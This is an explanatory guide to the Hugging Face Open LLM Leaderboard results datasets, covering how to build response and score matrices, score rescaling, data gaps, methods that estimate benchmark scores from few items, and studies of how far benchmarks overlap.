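# Research Use of the Hugging Face Open LLM Leaderboard Results Datasets

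## Getting the data and building a usable table

The Open LLM Leaderboard was a public ranking of language models that Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly downloadable models and datasets, ran from 2023 to March 2025. Users submitted models, and Hugging Face tested each one on the same benchmarks using its own computing cluster. It published the scores and the models' answers to the individual questions, or items. Hugging Face reports on its *OpenEvals* page that it evaluated more than 11,000 models. The first edition, Leaderboard v1, ran until June 2024, when Leaderboard v2 replaced it with an entirely different set of benchmarks.

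| Edition | Benchmark | What a model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| v1 | ARC | Answer multiple-choice school science questions |
| v1 | HellaSwag | Pick the most plausible continuation of a short passage |
| v1 | MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects |
| v1 | TruthfulQA | Avoid repeating common misconceptions |
| v1 | WinoGrande | Work out which person or thing a sentence refers to |
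| v1 | GSM8K | Solve school mathematics word problems |
| v2 | IFEval | Follow explicit instructions about format |
| v2 | BBH | Solve hard tasks in reasoning, language and world knowledge |
| v2 | MATH | Solve competition problems of the hardest level only |
| v2 | GPQA | Answer specialist questions in biology, physics and chemistry |
| v2 | MuSR | Solve puzzles of about 1,000 words, such as murder mysteries |
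| v2 | MMLU-Pro | Answer harder knowledge questions, most with ten options |

The v1 benchmarks differ greatly in size. *ONEBENCH to Test Them All* (Ghosh, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2024) lists 817 items for TruthfulQA, between 1,100 and 1,300 each for ARC, WinoGrande and GSM8K, 10,000 for HellaSwag and 13,800 for MMLU. The v1 average gives all six benchmarks equal weight, so one TruthfulQA item affects a model's overall score about 17 times as much as one MMLU item.

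Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* (2024), the launch post for v2, gives reasons for changing the tests that also matter to anyone using the v1 scores. Models had reached human level on HellaSwag, MMLU and ARC. Some fine-tuning sets included GSM8K and TruthfulQA, so high scores on those tests may reflect training on the test. The testing program also treated a colon as the end of a GSM8K answer, which penalised wordy models. The v1 data still includes the resulting GSM8K scores of 0 for several models, mostly from the company 01-ai, that later did decently on MATH.

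Leaderboard v2 closed to submissions on 13 March 2025 with 4,576 entries. A day later, the user burtenshaw announced its retirement on Hugging Face's site and pointed readers to rankings that other groups maintain.

### The files

Most work can begin with the summary data, the published tables with one overall score per model and benchmark. The main one is Hugging Face's "contents" dataset. For v1, it is a single file in Parquet, a table format that the Python library pandas reads directly. Each row is one tested version of a model. In v2, each row gives the model's name, its commit (the exact version of its files), the numerical precision of the run, the architecture, parameter count, model type and base model, and the raw and rescaled scores for every benchmark.

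The "results" dataset contains more detailed numerical results, including scores on the parts of a benchmark, according to Hugging Face staff members clefourrier and thomwolf. A third dataset, "requests", has one file per submission, with the submitting user and the status of the evaluation. Hugging Face's *FAQ* directs people there when a model has vanished from the queue, so researchers can use it to find out why an expected model is missing.

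The details data record each model's answers in a separate dataset for every model. In v2, the dataset's name is the model's name with the slash replaced by two underscores and "-details" added at the end. Each dataset has files for the separate subtasks. A complete run has 39 subtasks, according to the list in Hugging Face's viewer code: 24 for BBH, seven for MATH, three each for GPQA and MuSR, and one each for IFEval and MMLU-Pro. Each record covers one item. For example, a MuSR record that the user nicobuko quoted in *Wrong results or am i understanding something wrong?* has an item number, a story, a question about where Amy would look for a laptop, and the answer options. The GPQA details require a login because GPQA's creators restrict access to keep the questions out of training data. The three GPQA subsets also overlap, so one question can appear up to three times.

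For v1, Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard Archive* holds 7,059 datasets, nearly all of them details datasets for single models. The v1 contents table has about 7,260 rows, or about 200 more rows than there are datasets. The names of details datasets don't include precision, so two rows for the same model at different precisions can point to the same dataset. The links in the table also use the address "open-llm-leaderboard", but the archive is now under "open-llm-leaderboard-old". A download script has to handle both the shared datasets and the outdated links.

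### From answers to scores

A response matrix has a row per model and a column per item, usually with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Averaging each model's entries within each benchmark gives a score matrix, with a row per model and a column per benchmark. In this invented example, benchmark P has four items and benchmark Q has two.

| Model | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | Q1 | Q2 | Score on P | Score on Q |
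|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 75% | 50% |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 100% |

Models B and C have the same score on P, but they answered entirely different questions correctly. The score matrix doesn't record this difference, so methods for shortening benchmarks, such as tinyBenchmarks and metabench, start from the response matrix. Much of the work on overlap and prediction needs only scores, though a benchmark can have more than one score column. For example, Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed the subtasks of BBH as separate columns.

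To build the response matrix for v2, a researcher picks models from the contents table, opens the file for each subtask, and labels each column with the subtask and item number. Missing answers should stay blank, since a 0 would count them as wrong. The researcher can then check the matrix against the published raw scores. If a model's item scores on a benchmark do not average to its raw score, after allowing for how the benchmark combines its subtasks, an error was made in building the matrix.

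Four statistical terms recur in studies of these tables.

- A rank correlation measures how far two lists put the same models in the same order, from 1 for identical order to −1 for the reverse; Kendall's version, which Ghosh and colleagues use, is the share of model pairs that both lists order alike minus the share they order oppositely.
- A principal component is a weighted sum of the columns, with the weights chosen to capture as much as possible of the variation between models that earlier components have not captured.
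- The mean absolute error is the average distance between predicted and true scores, whatever the direction of the miss.
- The root mean square error is the square root of the average squared miss, so a few large misses raise it more than many small ones.

### Raw and rescaled scores

A model that guesses at random on a four-option test gets about 25%, and on a ten-option test about 10%. Leaderboard v2 therefore displays scores on a scale where guessing earns 0 and a perfect result earns 100. A maintainer spelled out the rule in answer to Ilyasch2, who asked about it in *Raw results to normalized results*:

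rescaled score = 100 × (raw score − chance) / (1 − chance)

Chance is 1 divided by the number of options, and any score below chance becomes 0. A raw 35% on a four-option test gives (0.35 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 13.3%. The same formula reproduces the published table, where a raw GPQA score of 0.343 appears as 12.4. For IFEval and MATH, where guessing scores 0, the scores only change from fractions to percentages.

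The change can reverse a ranking. The launch post gives an example in which model A scores 0 on a test that requires written answers and 52 on a two-option test, while model B scores 10 and 40. A's raw average is 26 and B's is 25. On the new scale, A's 52 becomes 4 and B's 40 becomes 0, so B ranks higher with an average of 5 to A's 2.

Rescaled scores for BBH and MuSR have to be calculated from the subtask scores, because Hugging Face rescales each subtask before averaging. The three MuSR subtasks have two, five and three answer options, so random guessing earns a different score on each, and models with similar raw averages can have different rescaled averages. For example, in a copy of the v2 table on Hugging Face, Matter-0.2-7B-DPO and Yi-34B-200K have raw MuSR scores of 38.1% and 38.2% but rescaled scores of 5.9 and 9.4.

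The chance levels are also approximate. ekurtic pointed out in *Normalization for MMLU-Pro doesn't make sense* that the rule assumes ten options for every MMLU-Pro item, but about 17% of the items have fewer. recojt found a similar mismatch in *Normalization for MuSR object placement*, where the rule assumes five options but the questions have two to five. In both cases, guessing should earn slightly more than zero. Raw scores are usually better for statistical work, since normalization also turns every below-chance score into zero, which erases differences among weak models. In the same table, Yi-Coder-9B-Chat scores 24.7% on GPQA, which becomes 0, as would a much lower score.

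All v1 scores are raw, a maintainer said in reply to Abulaphia's question, *are benchmark scores normalised to a baseline?* The Evaluation Harness, the open-source program used to test models for both editions, also outputs raw scores. Hugging Face told chenxiaobooo, who had asked *Is the score computed by lm-eval-harness normalized?*, that it rescales scores only for display. Anyone adding a new model to the v2 table therefore needs to compare its harness scores with the raw columns.

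### Gaps, repeats and relatives

The v2 details datasets vary in length. Among about 160 of them listed on Hugging Face, the most common row counts are near 43,200 and 48,200, but one version of Mixtral-8x22B has 9,400 rows and a Nous-Hermes model has 80,900. Hugging Face does not explain the differences. Whatever the reason, row counts do not equal item counts. In v1, Hugging Face provides a "latest" split for each task beside the dated runs, and warns that successive runs may not cover the same tasks. Loading everything can therefore count an answer twice, and loading only the newest run can miss a benchmark. A sensible routine is to take the newest complete run for each subtask and count distinct items. albertvillanova's tool, *open-llm-leaderboard-results-explore-dataframe*, likewise keeps the latest result per model.

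The summary data also has gaps. For example, one quantized version of OPT-1.3B in the v1 table on Hugging Face has no TruthfulQA score and therefore no average.

Repeated models are harder to spot than repeated runs. According to Hugging Face's FAQ, a model can appear several times because users submitted different commits or precisions. A search for matching names finds these repeated runs but misses pairs such as T-VisStar-7B-v0.1 and T-VisStar-v0.1. Comparing scores catches such pairs, since these two models agree on all six v2 scores to the last published decimal despite having different commits.

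Many entries derive from other models, either as fine-tunes, which are existing models trained further, or as merges, which combine the weights of several models. The v2 table has six merges of Gemma 2 models by a single user, zelk12, whose raw BBH scores all lie between 59.8% and 61.0%. Treating them as six independent observations overstates how much evidence the data contain. Prediction also looks easier than it is if some of these related models are used to fit a method and others to test it. Keeping all descendants of a base model together, in either the fitting set or the test set, avoids this second problem.

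The table's "Base Model" column is only partly reliable. For instance, it lists Qwen-2.5-14B-Hindi as its own base, but correctly lists Qwen2.5-14B as the base of a second Hindi model from the same group.

### Choosing which models to keep

One common approach is to drop flagged and merged models. A flag means that users reported a model for unfair practices, such as training on the test data or copying another model without credit, so an unflagged model may have problems that no one reported. Hugging Face warns that merged models can do well on tests without being better in real use.

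The filter columns need checking first. In v1, the "Merged" column appears to be inverted, with ordinary fine-tunes marked true and many merges marked false. "Flagged" is true in every row of the v1 table, so a script that drops flagged models would delete them all. In v2, the zelk12 merges have the type "base merges and moerges" but are marked false under "Merged", while the two T-VisStar models are marked true but have other types, so a v2 filter for merges should use both the type and "Merged" columns.

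Ghosh and colleagues used the 100 most downloaded models from the Leaderboard for ONEBench, which pools items from several sources and ranks models on any chosen subset of them. Selecting by downloads favours models that people use and removes most obscure variants, but popular models can still share a base. Download counts also change, so the method description should include the date of the count. The sample worked for their purpose, as their way of combining item-level results reproduced the Leaderboard's ranking of these models almost exactly, with a Kendall correlation of 0.99. That result does not show that the sample suits statistical methods that assume independent rows. Other samples are larger, such as the 349 models in a study of correlated errors.

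Researchers can also keep only models from the curated list of trusted providers, which has its own column in both editions. This gives a smaller, cleaner table but removes most of the community's fine-tunes. The right choice depends on the research question, because many related models can be used to estimate how hard an item is, but they need to be removed when counting independent abilities.

### What uniform testing gives and what is missing

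Hugging Face started the Leaderboard because its researchers could not reproduce published scores, which often came from prompts and settings that favored the model. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* showed that different implementations of MMLU gave the same models different scores and even different rankings. The Leaderboard gave every model in an edition the same questions in the same order. A score gap between two models is therefore much less likely to come from the test set-up, which makes the columns suitable for correlation and prediction.

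The evaluation setup in v2 was uniform except that submitters could choose whether to run a model with its chat template, the formatting that chat models expect around a message. The table records this choice, so researchers can compare models run with the same setting.

Closed models are absent because Hugging Face could not run them on its own cluster and their providers can change them without notice. The datasets also omit all models released after March 2025 and models that needed custom code outside a stable version of the company's transformers library.

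Hugging Face's present system covers newer models but has a separate ranking for each benchmark, which gathers scores from model pages and outside sources, according to *Accessing Benchmark Leaderboard Data*. Each entry lists its source and whether anyone has independently verified the result. A single Parquet file combines the scores across benchmarks, so a researcher can build a current score matrix in a few lines of code. However, a column may mix scores obtained with different prompts and settings. The entries also contain only overall scores, not answers to individual items, so they cannot be used to build a response matrix.

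## Estimating a model's score from a few questions

Researchers can use a response matrix to test another model with far less computation. The answers of the models in the matrix, called source models, show which items are hard and which ones models tend to get right or wrong together. A researcher uses this information to choose a small set of items, runs a new model (the target model) on only those items, and predicts its score on the whole benchmark. This helps most when developers test a model many times, for example at intervals during training or with different prompts.

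The simplest method, which needs no source models, is to pick items at random and use the target's score on them as the estimate. If the target gets 62 of 100 items right, the estimate is 62%, with a standard error of √(0.62 × 0.38 / 100), or about 4.9 points. Roughly a third of such estimates miss the true score by more than one standard error. Halving the standard error takes four times as many items, so researchers have looked for ways to get more precise estimates from the same number of items.

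### tinyBenchmarks

Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, used item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models from educational testing. IRT gives the chance of a right answer from the test-taker's ability and the item's properties. In the two-parameter version, this chance is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−α·θ + β))

- θ (theta) is the model's latent ability, which nobody observes directly and the method infers from the model's answers. It is a list of numbers, one for each of several abilities.
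- α (alpha) belongs to the item. It is a list of the same length and shows how strongly the item depends on each ability. The product α·θ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results.
- β (beta) also belongs to the item. It is a single number, and a higher β makes a right answer less likely.

For example, suppose there is only one ability and an item has α = 2 and β = 1. A model with ability 1 then has a 73% chance of answering correctly, and a model with ability 0 has a 27% chance. If α were 0.5, the chances would be 38% and 27%, so the item would distinguish the two models much less well.

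Maia Polo and colleagues estimate all these numbers together from the source models' answers. They try 2, 5, 10 and 15 abilities and keep the number that best predicts answers left out of the fit. They then estimate a target's score as follows:

1. Sort the items into groups with similar α and β, using k-means clustering. The number of groups equals the number of items the target will answer.
2. Take the item closest to the centre of each group as its "anchor", and weight it by the group's share of the benchmark. An anchor for 30 of 1,000 items has a weight of 0.03.
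3. Run the target on the anchors and estimate its θ from the answers, keeping every α and β fixed.
4. Use the formula to calculate the target's chance of getting each remaining item right.

One estimate of the target's score is the total weight of the anchors it gets right. A second estimate, p-IRT, combines its actual results on the anchors with its calculated chance of answering each of the other items correctly. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, the target gets 62 of 100 anchors right, and its average chance on the other 900 items is 58%. The p-IRT estimate is (62 + 0.58 × 900) / 1,000, or 58.4%.

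Nine tenths of that estimate comes from the formula, so p-IRT can be badly off if the formula describes the target poorly. The anchor score relies less on the formula but more on luck, because it rests on only 100 answers. The final method, gp-IRT, blends the two:

gp-IRT = λ × anchor score + (1 − λ) × p-IRT

If all anchors have equal weight, the anchor score is 62%, and a blending weight λ of 0.5 gives 60.2%.

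The method sets λ to b² / (b² + s²/4n), where n is the number of anchors, s² is the variance of the individual right-or-wrong marks, and b is the typical error of the IRT predictions. Fitting IRT to some of the source models and predicting the scores of the others gives an estimate of b. The factor of 4 comes from assuming that anchors have half the random error of randomly chosen items. With 100 anchors and a variance of 0.24, λ is 0.5 when b is about 2.4 points. More anchors increase λ, which gives the real answers more influence.

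Maia Polo and colleagues tested the method on 395 models from Leaderboard v1, using 75% as source models and the rest as targets. They split the models at random in one test and used the newest models as targets in another. With 100 items per benchmark (600 of about 29,000 in total), the average error was about 2 points or less in both tests.

The result for MMLU alone is more impressive than the result for the overall score. Averaging six benchmarks cancels out some of the error, so even 600 random items would give a standard error of only about 2 points for the overall score. On MMLU, the method used 100 of 14,000 items and had an average error of 1.9 points on the newest models, compared with nearly 4 points for a random sample of the same size. In the random split, only one target, a very weak model, had an error above 4 points on MMLU.

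Maia Polo and colleagues also tested 40 models specialised in fields such as code, biology and finance, which may be good at a few MMLU subjects and weak at others. Estimates from the IRT anchors were only slightly less accurate for these models, while accuracy fell much more with anchors from a simpler method that groups items by which source models got them right. They still expect larger errors for models that fail easy items but solve hard ones, and for models much stronger than the sources. They recommend updating the anchors and the IRT fit regularly with newer models.

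### metabench

Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) shortened the same six benchmarks in *metabench*, using more than 5,000 models. They argued that tinyBenchmarks estimates too many parameters from too few models. With 15 abilities, it has to estimate 16 parameters for each item from only about 300 source models. This is a good reason to distrust the individual parameters, but the predicted scores can still be accurate, as the tests on new models showed. metabench avoids the problem by using a single ability for each benchmark.

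Kipnis and colleagues first removed items that more than 95% of models got right, items with too little variation, and items whose answers had almost no correlation with the total score. This cut HellaSwag from about 10,000 items to 5,711. For each benchmark, they then drew 10,000 random sets of 350 items and kept the set that best predicted the full score.

They chose the final items by Fisher information, which measures how much an answer helps to pin down a model's ability. For the two-parameter model with one ability, the formula is

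information = α² × p × (1 − p)

An item gives the most information about models that have a 50% chance of getting it right. With α = 2, the information is 1.0 for such a model but only 0.36 for a model with a 90% chance. Kipnis and colleagues divided the ability scale into bands and chose the most informative item in each band, so that the test would work for both weak and strong models. They objected that clustering, as in tinyBenchmarks, can leave parts of the scale poorly covered.

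metabench keeps 858 of the original 28,632 items, with between 93 (HellaSwag) and 237 (GSM8K) per benchmark. It predicts full scores with a generalized additive model, a regression that fits a smooth curve for each predictor and adds the curves together. On new models, the root mean square error averaged 1.24 points per benchmark and was 0.58 points for the overall score. These predictions use answers from all six benchmarks. Using only items from the benchmark being predicted raised the average error to 1.6 points.

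Choosing items carefully accounts for only part of this accuracy, because the best of 10,000 random selections of the same size predicted the overall score with an error of 0.80 points. Kipnis and colleagues report a mean absolute error about half that of tinyBenchmarks. However, metabench uses 858 items instead of 600 and has more than ten times as many source models, so the comparison does not show which method is better under equal conditions.

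Kipnis and colleagues then applied factor analysis, a method for finding a few hidden factors behind a set of correlated measurements, to the six estimated abilities. A single factor accounted for 79.3% of the variability and had a correlation of 0.94 with the overall score. It was most closely related to WinoGrande and least closely to GSM8K. They interpret it as a general ability for reasoning and knowledge.

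Related models could also contribute to this pattern, and the authors acknowledge that their models are not independent. When they kept only the latest model from each user, the distribution of scores hardly changed. But different users often fine-tune the same base model, so this check removes only some of the related models.

A short public test is also easier to train on than a long one. Kipnis and colleagues therefore made a second version with entirely different items. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on the first version, its score rose by 5.8 points on that version and 0.4 points on the second. For Llama 3.2 3B, the gains were 8.1 and 3.3 points. A large gap between a model's scores on the two versions can therefore reveal this kind of training, but training on the first version can also raise scores on the second.

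### Random items and stronger targets

*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 methods for estimating a model's score on 19 benchmarks. Seven of the benchmarks came from the Leaderboard, with answers from 448 models. In the main tests, each method could use only 50 questions per benchmark.

In the first test, a random 75% of the models served as sources and the rest as targets. The plain average of 50 random items differed from the true score by a mean of 4.8 points, and gp-IRT reduced this error by 30%. A much simpler method reduced the same error by 37%. It predicts the full score from the answers to 50 random items using ridge regression, a linear formula with a penalty on large weights. Trying 10,000 random sets and keeping the best one increased the reduction only to 42%, so most of the gain came from the regression rather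 than the choice of items.

The second test used the weakest half of the models as sources and the top 30% as targets. The plain average did about as well as before, with an error of 4.6 points, but the error of regression on random items rose from 2.9 to 13.6 points. The regression had learned how answers relate to scores among weak models, and that relationship did not hold for strong ones. gp-IRT was only slightly worse than the plain average, at 4.7 points, probably because part of its estimate is a weighted average of real answers.

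This test is harder than the split by date in tinyBenchmarks, because a newer model is not always stronger than the older ones. It is also closer to what many developers need, since they often test a model they expect to beat its predecessors. Strong models released since the Leaderboard closed are probably better than any available source model.

Zhang and colleagues found one method that beat the plain average in both tests, augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW). It starts with the target's score on random items and corrects for the chance that these items were unusually easy or hard. For each target, a ridge regression learns to predict the target's answer to an item from the source models' answers to the same item. With n items in the sample and N in the benchmark, the estimate is

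score on the sample + (1 − n/N) × (average prediction for the other items − average prediction for the sample)

Suppose the target gets 62 of 100 sampled items right in a benchmark of 1,000. If the regression predicts 65% on the sample and 60% on the other items, the sample was probably easier than the rest. The correction is 0.9 × (60 − 65), or −4.5 points, which lowers the estimate from 62% to 57.5%.

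If the predictions are all too high or too low by the same amount, the error cancels out in the subtraction. If the source models' answers are useless for predicting the target's, the regression can predict the same value for every item, which makes the estimate equal to the plain average. This makes AIPW safer for unusual targets but also limits the gain. With 50 items, AIPW reduced the error by 30% for targets similar to the sources and by 13% for stronger ones. With 200 items, the reductions were 12% and 2%.

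Using more items is another option. Zhang and colleagues' averaged results only partly support their conclusion that no method beats a plain average of twice as many random items. For targets similar to the sources, regression on 50 random items had an error of 2.9 points, against 3.3 for the plain average of 100. For stronger targets, the plain average of 100 items had an error of 3.1 points, clearly lower than that of any method with 50.

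### Choosing items for regression

*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) found that the choice of items does help. The study used the same 448 Leaderboard models and selected items with minimum redundancy maximum relevance (mRMR), a method based on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

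mRMR first picks the item with the highest mutual information with the full score. For each later pick, it divides each remaining item's mutual information with the full score by its average mutual information with the items already picked, and takes the item with the highest ratio. This favours items that predict the score well without repeating information from the items already picked. In practice, mRMR mostly picks items of medium difficulty.

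Bowyer and colleagues then predict the full score with kernel ridge regression, which also accounts for pairs of items. Getting two particular items right can therefore add more or less to the prediction than the sum of what each would add alone.

The table gives mean absolute errors in points. The 50-item results are averages over the 19 benchmarks used by Zhang and colleagues. The 10% results are from Bowyer and colleagues, who used 30 source models and the seven Leaderboard benchmarks. In both studies, the stronger targets are the top 30% of models, and their source models come from the bottom half.

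| Method | 50 items, similar targets | 50 items, stronger targets | 10% of items, similar targets | 10% of items, stronger targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of random items | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Random items with ridge regression | 2.9 | 13.6 | – | – |
| Best of 10,000 random sets with ridge regression | 2.7 | 12.8 | 1.9 | 10.5 |
| gp-IRT | 3.3 | 4.7 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| AIPW | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
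| mRMR with kernel ridge regression | – | – | 1.5 | 10.5 |

For similar targets, mRMR had the lowest error. Some of this advantage came from the kernel regression, since mRMR with ordinary ridge regression had an error of 1.8 points. The choice of items also mattered, since the best of 10,000 random sets had an error of 1.9 points with the same kernel regression, about a fifth more than mRMR.

For stronger targets, mRMR failed as badly as the other regression methods. It also put about 24% of model pairs in the wrong order, compared with 12% for AIPW.

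New model families were much less of a problem. When Bowyer and colleagues held out one family at a time, such as Qwen or Google's models, the error of mRMR stayed at 1.5 points. However, they grouped models by the family name on the Leaderboard, which for several families is the name of the organisation that published them. The sources could therefore still include other groups' fine-tunes of a held-out model.

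The two studies disagree about how much item choice matters, partly because Zhang and colleagues did not test mRMR. The clustering methods they tested pick items that represent the whole benchmark, but these are not necessarily the best items for a regression.

The numbers of models and items probably also matter. On the Leaderboard benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues had 336 source models and 50 items, which is almost seven models per regression weight. That may be enough to find good weights for nearly any set of items. Bowyer and colleagues had 30 source models in the tests shown here, and 10% of a benchmark ranges from 54 items for IFEval to about 1,200 for MMLU-Pro. With fewer models than weights, the regression cannot estimate each weight well, so it should benefit more from items that don't repeat each other.

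Choosing informative items also requires enough source models. With only 15, mRMR could not reliably identify them, and gp-IRT had lower errors. Kernel regression's advantage over gp-IRT also shrank as the ratio of source models to items fell.

Other evidence for careful selection is harder to compare. *Rethinking LLM Evaluation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) selected items from Leaderboard v1 data with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best sets of items found so far. With 200 items, this reduced the error from 1.95 points for random items to 0.86 on GSM8K, but only from 1.20 to 1.06 on HellaSwag. The paper's prediction formula uses only the share of chosen items that a model gets right, as does the random baseline in metabench. Neither study compares its chosen items with random items that each have their own regression weight, the method that did so well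 for Zhang and colleagues. A test of mRMR with several hundred source models and 50 items would settle more directly whether careful selection helps, but neither Zhang and colleagues nor Bowyer and colleagues ran one.

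## Measuring how much the benchmarks overlap

A few items can represent a whole benchmark because items overlap, and benchmarks can overlap too. If models that do well on one benchmark also do well on the other five, a researcher learns little more from running all six than from running one. If two benchmarks put every model in the same order, either one can be used to rank them.

To measure the overlap, a researcher starts from the score matrix:

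1. Choose the models and take one column of scores per benchmark.
2. Calculate the correlation between each pair of columns. Six benchmarks make 15 pairs. Some studies use Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, and others use Spearman's rank correlation, which applies the same formula to the models' ranks.
3. Subtract each column's mean and find the principal components. Each component has an eigenvalue, the amount of variance it captures.
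4. Combine the eigenvalues into an estimate of the number of independent signals.

For the last step, Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, use effective dimensionality (ED). With λ₁, λ₂ and so on as the eigenvalues, the formula is

ED = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

ED is 1 if one component captures all the variance and 6 if six components capture equal amounts. For two benchmarks with equal variance and a correlation of r, the formula reduces to 2 / (1 + r²). ED is therefore 2 when the two benchmarks are uncorrelated, 1.6 when their correlation is 0.5, and 1.04 when it is 0.96.

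### Results for Leaderboard v2

Across all 4,576 models, Sha and Zhao found an ED of 1.66 for the six benchmarks, or 0.28 independent signals per benchmark. If the scores had been unrelated, the ED would have been almost 6. All 15 pairwise correlations were positive, and the first component explained 75.6% of the variance.

BBH and MMLU-Pro overlap most, with a rank correlation of 0.96. The correlation stays high in subsets of the models, from 0.883 among models with at least 30 billion parameters to 0.971 in the Qwen family. Removing MMLU-Pro changes ED by less than 0.02. IFEval correlates least with the other benchmarks (only 0.32 with MuSR), and removing it changes ED the most, by 0.30.

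ED squares the eigenvalues, which gives small components very little weight, so an ED of 1.66 does not mean that two benchmarks could replace all six. If one component captured 75% of the variance and five others captured 5% each, ED would be only 1.74, even though all five could reflect real differences between models. The model with the highest average score on the Leaderboard ranks 441st on MATH, which a single overall ranking would not show.

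Even removing MMLU-Pro drops the top model to fourth and moves 1,477 models by more than 100 places, although the new ranking has a Kendall correlation of 0.946 with the old one. Many models have similar averages, so small changes in score can move them many places. The average also counts BBH and MMLU-Pro separately, which gives their shared signal about a third of the total weight. Dropping either one reduces that weight even if it removes hardly any information.

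### Why the answer depends on the models and the scores

The ED of a set of benchmarks depends on which models are tested. In the seven groups of models that Sha and Zhao tested, the ED of the six benchmarks ranged from 1.49 to 2.20. They also sorted all the models by average score and calculated ED for 500 at a time. It was 2.65 among the weakest models, fell to 1.40 in the upper middle, and rose to 2.52 among the strongest. They suggest that the strongest models differ more because their developers had different priorities, such as reasoning or following instructions.

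ED also changes when the columns are individual subtasks or questions:

| Columns | Models | ED | Share of variance in the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 benchmark scores | 4,576 | 1.66 | 75.6% |
| 43 subtask scores | 188 | 4.5 | 41.2% |
| 24 BBH subtasks | 188 | 4.4 | 41.8% |
| 7 MATH subtasks | 188 | 1.3 | 88.5% |
| 12,257 MMLU-Pro questions | 47 | 6.8 | 36.4% |

Averaging subtasks into one benchmark score hides differences between them that separate scores can reveal. BBH combines tasks as different as detecting sarcasm and evaluating logical expressions, while the MATH subtasks all test mathematics.

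Splitting scores also adds noise because a single right-or-wrong answer depends partly on luck, which spreads variance over many small components. In simulations with a known number of abilities, ED overestimated that number by a factor of 1.5 to 8. For MMLU-Pro, ED is 1.1 when the columns are its 14 subjects and 6.8 when they are its questions. With 118 models from the Leaderboard's details data, the question-level ED rises to 20.8. ED is useful for comparing benchmarks with similar numbers of models and columns, but not for counting abilities.

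The rise from 1.66 to 4.5 is due partly to finer scores and partly to the two results coming from different models. The 188 models are a selected group that includes many well-known ones. MATH and MuSR have a correlation of −0.64 in this group but about +0.5 across the whole Leaderboard. Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal largely to model size. However, after they controlled for size, the correlations were still −0.625 in the group and +0.32 across the Leaderboard, so something else about the selection must matter.

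BBH shows the effect of model selection more clearly. Kearns calculated BBH subtask scores for 4,395 Leaderboard models, and the first component captured about 76% of the variance, compared with 42% for the 188 models. With a 76% share, ED can be at most 1 / 0.76², or about 1.7, far below the 4.4 in the table. Kearns merged some subtasks and left one out of each analysis, but these small changes are unlikely to explain such a large gap. A study that reports ED should therefore list its models and, if possible, repeat the calculation on several subsets.

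### The search for a general factor

Psychologists have studied the same pattern in people for over a century. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and a single general factor typically accounts for 40% to 50% of the variance in scores. Ilić and Gignac (2023) looked for such a factor in language models in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. The 2024 journal version uses Leaderboard v1 scores downloaded in March of that year.

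They started with 3,862 models, then used a clustering method to remove near-duplicates and dropped models that had disappeared from the site, which left 2,415. They then treated two models as too similar if they had the same number of parameters and their names differed by 20 or fewer single-character changes. This left 591 models. The main results were much the same with the larger samples.

The 12 tests were HellaSwag, WinoGrande, GSM8K and nine tests built from MMLU questions. All the correlations between them were positive and averaged 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 for human mental tests. Test length explains part of the difference, since longer tests contain less random error and people would tire before answering thousands of questions. The average correlation among the six shortest tests was 0.63.

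Ilić and Gignac expected a general factor and four narrower ones, for reasoning, mathematical knowledge, reading and specialised knowledge. That model produced negative variances, which are impossible. A model with only one factor fitted poorly. They settled on a model with a general factor for all 12 tests, a narrower factor for knowledge and reading, and extra links between three pairs of similar tests.

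In this final model, the general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance. Ilić and Gignac calculated this figure by squaring each test's loading (its correlation with the factor) and averaging the 12 results. The exact percentage deserves some caution because they chose the model after others had failed on the same data. The tests also cover a narrow range. Three of the MMLU tests correlate with each other at 0.98 or more, so including all three is close to counting one test three times. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that similar tests may have inflated the factor.

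Ilić and Gignac also ask whether the factor reflects intelligence or achievement. Intelligence, as they use the term, involves solving new problems, while achievement can come from practice on similar material. Language models train on so much text that researchers cannot easily tell which benchmark questions are new to a model. They therefore call the factor "artificial general ability" and leave the question open.

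Other studies, including metabench, show a similar pattern. Outside the Leaderboard, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounts for 75% of the variance in ten benchmarks across 156 models. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), the first component accounts for 90% of the variance in five benchmarks, but across only 19 models.

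### Size and shared training

A general factor summarises correlations but doesn't explain them. Larger models tend to do better on most benchmarks, so two benchmarks can correlate even if they measure separate abilities. If two benchmarks each have a correlation of 0.7 with model size and are otherwise unrelated, their correlation with each other will be 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49.

Shared training can have the same effect. A table might contain 50 fine-tunes of a strong base model and 50 of a weak one. If the strong base is better at both arithmetic and history, its fine-tunes probably will be too, and scores in the two subjects will correlate strongly across the 100 models. That correlation would mostly reflect a single difference between the two base models. The name check that Ilić and Gignac used would miss many of these related models, because fine-tunes of the same base often have very different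 names.

Kearns argues that the general factor in these studies is largely a proxy for model size. To test this, Kearns predicted each BBH subtask score from the model's parameter count and then correlated the prediction errors across subtasks. The average correlation between subtasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains part of the overlap but leaves much of it unexplained. Ilić and Gignac likewise found that parameter count explained only about a quarter of the variation in their general factor, with the largest gains below 10 billion parameters.

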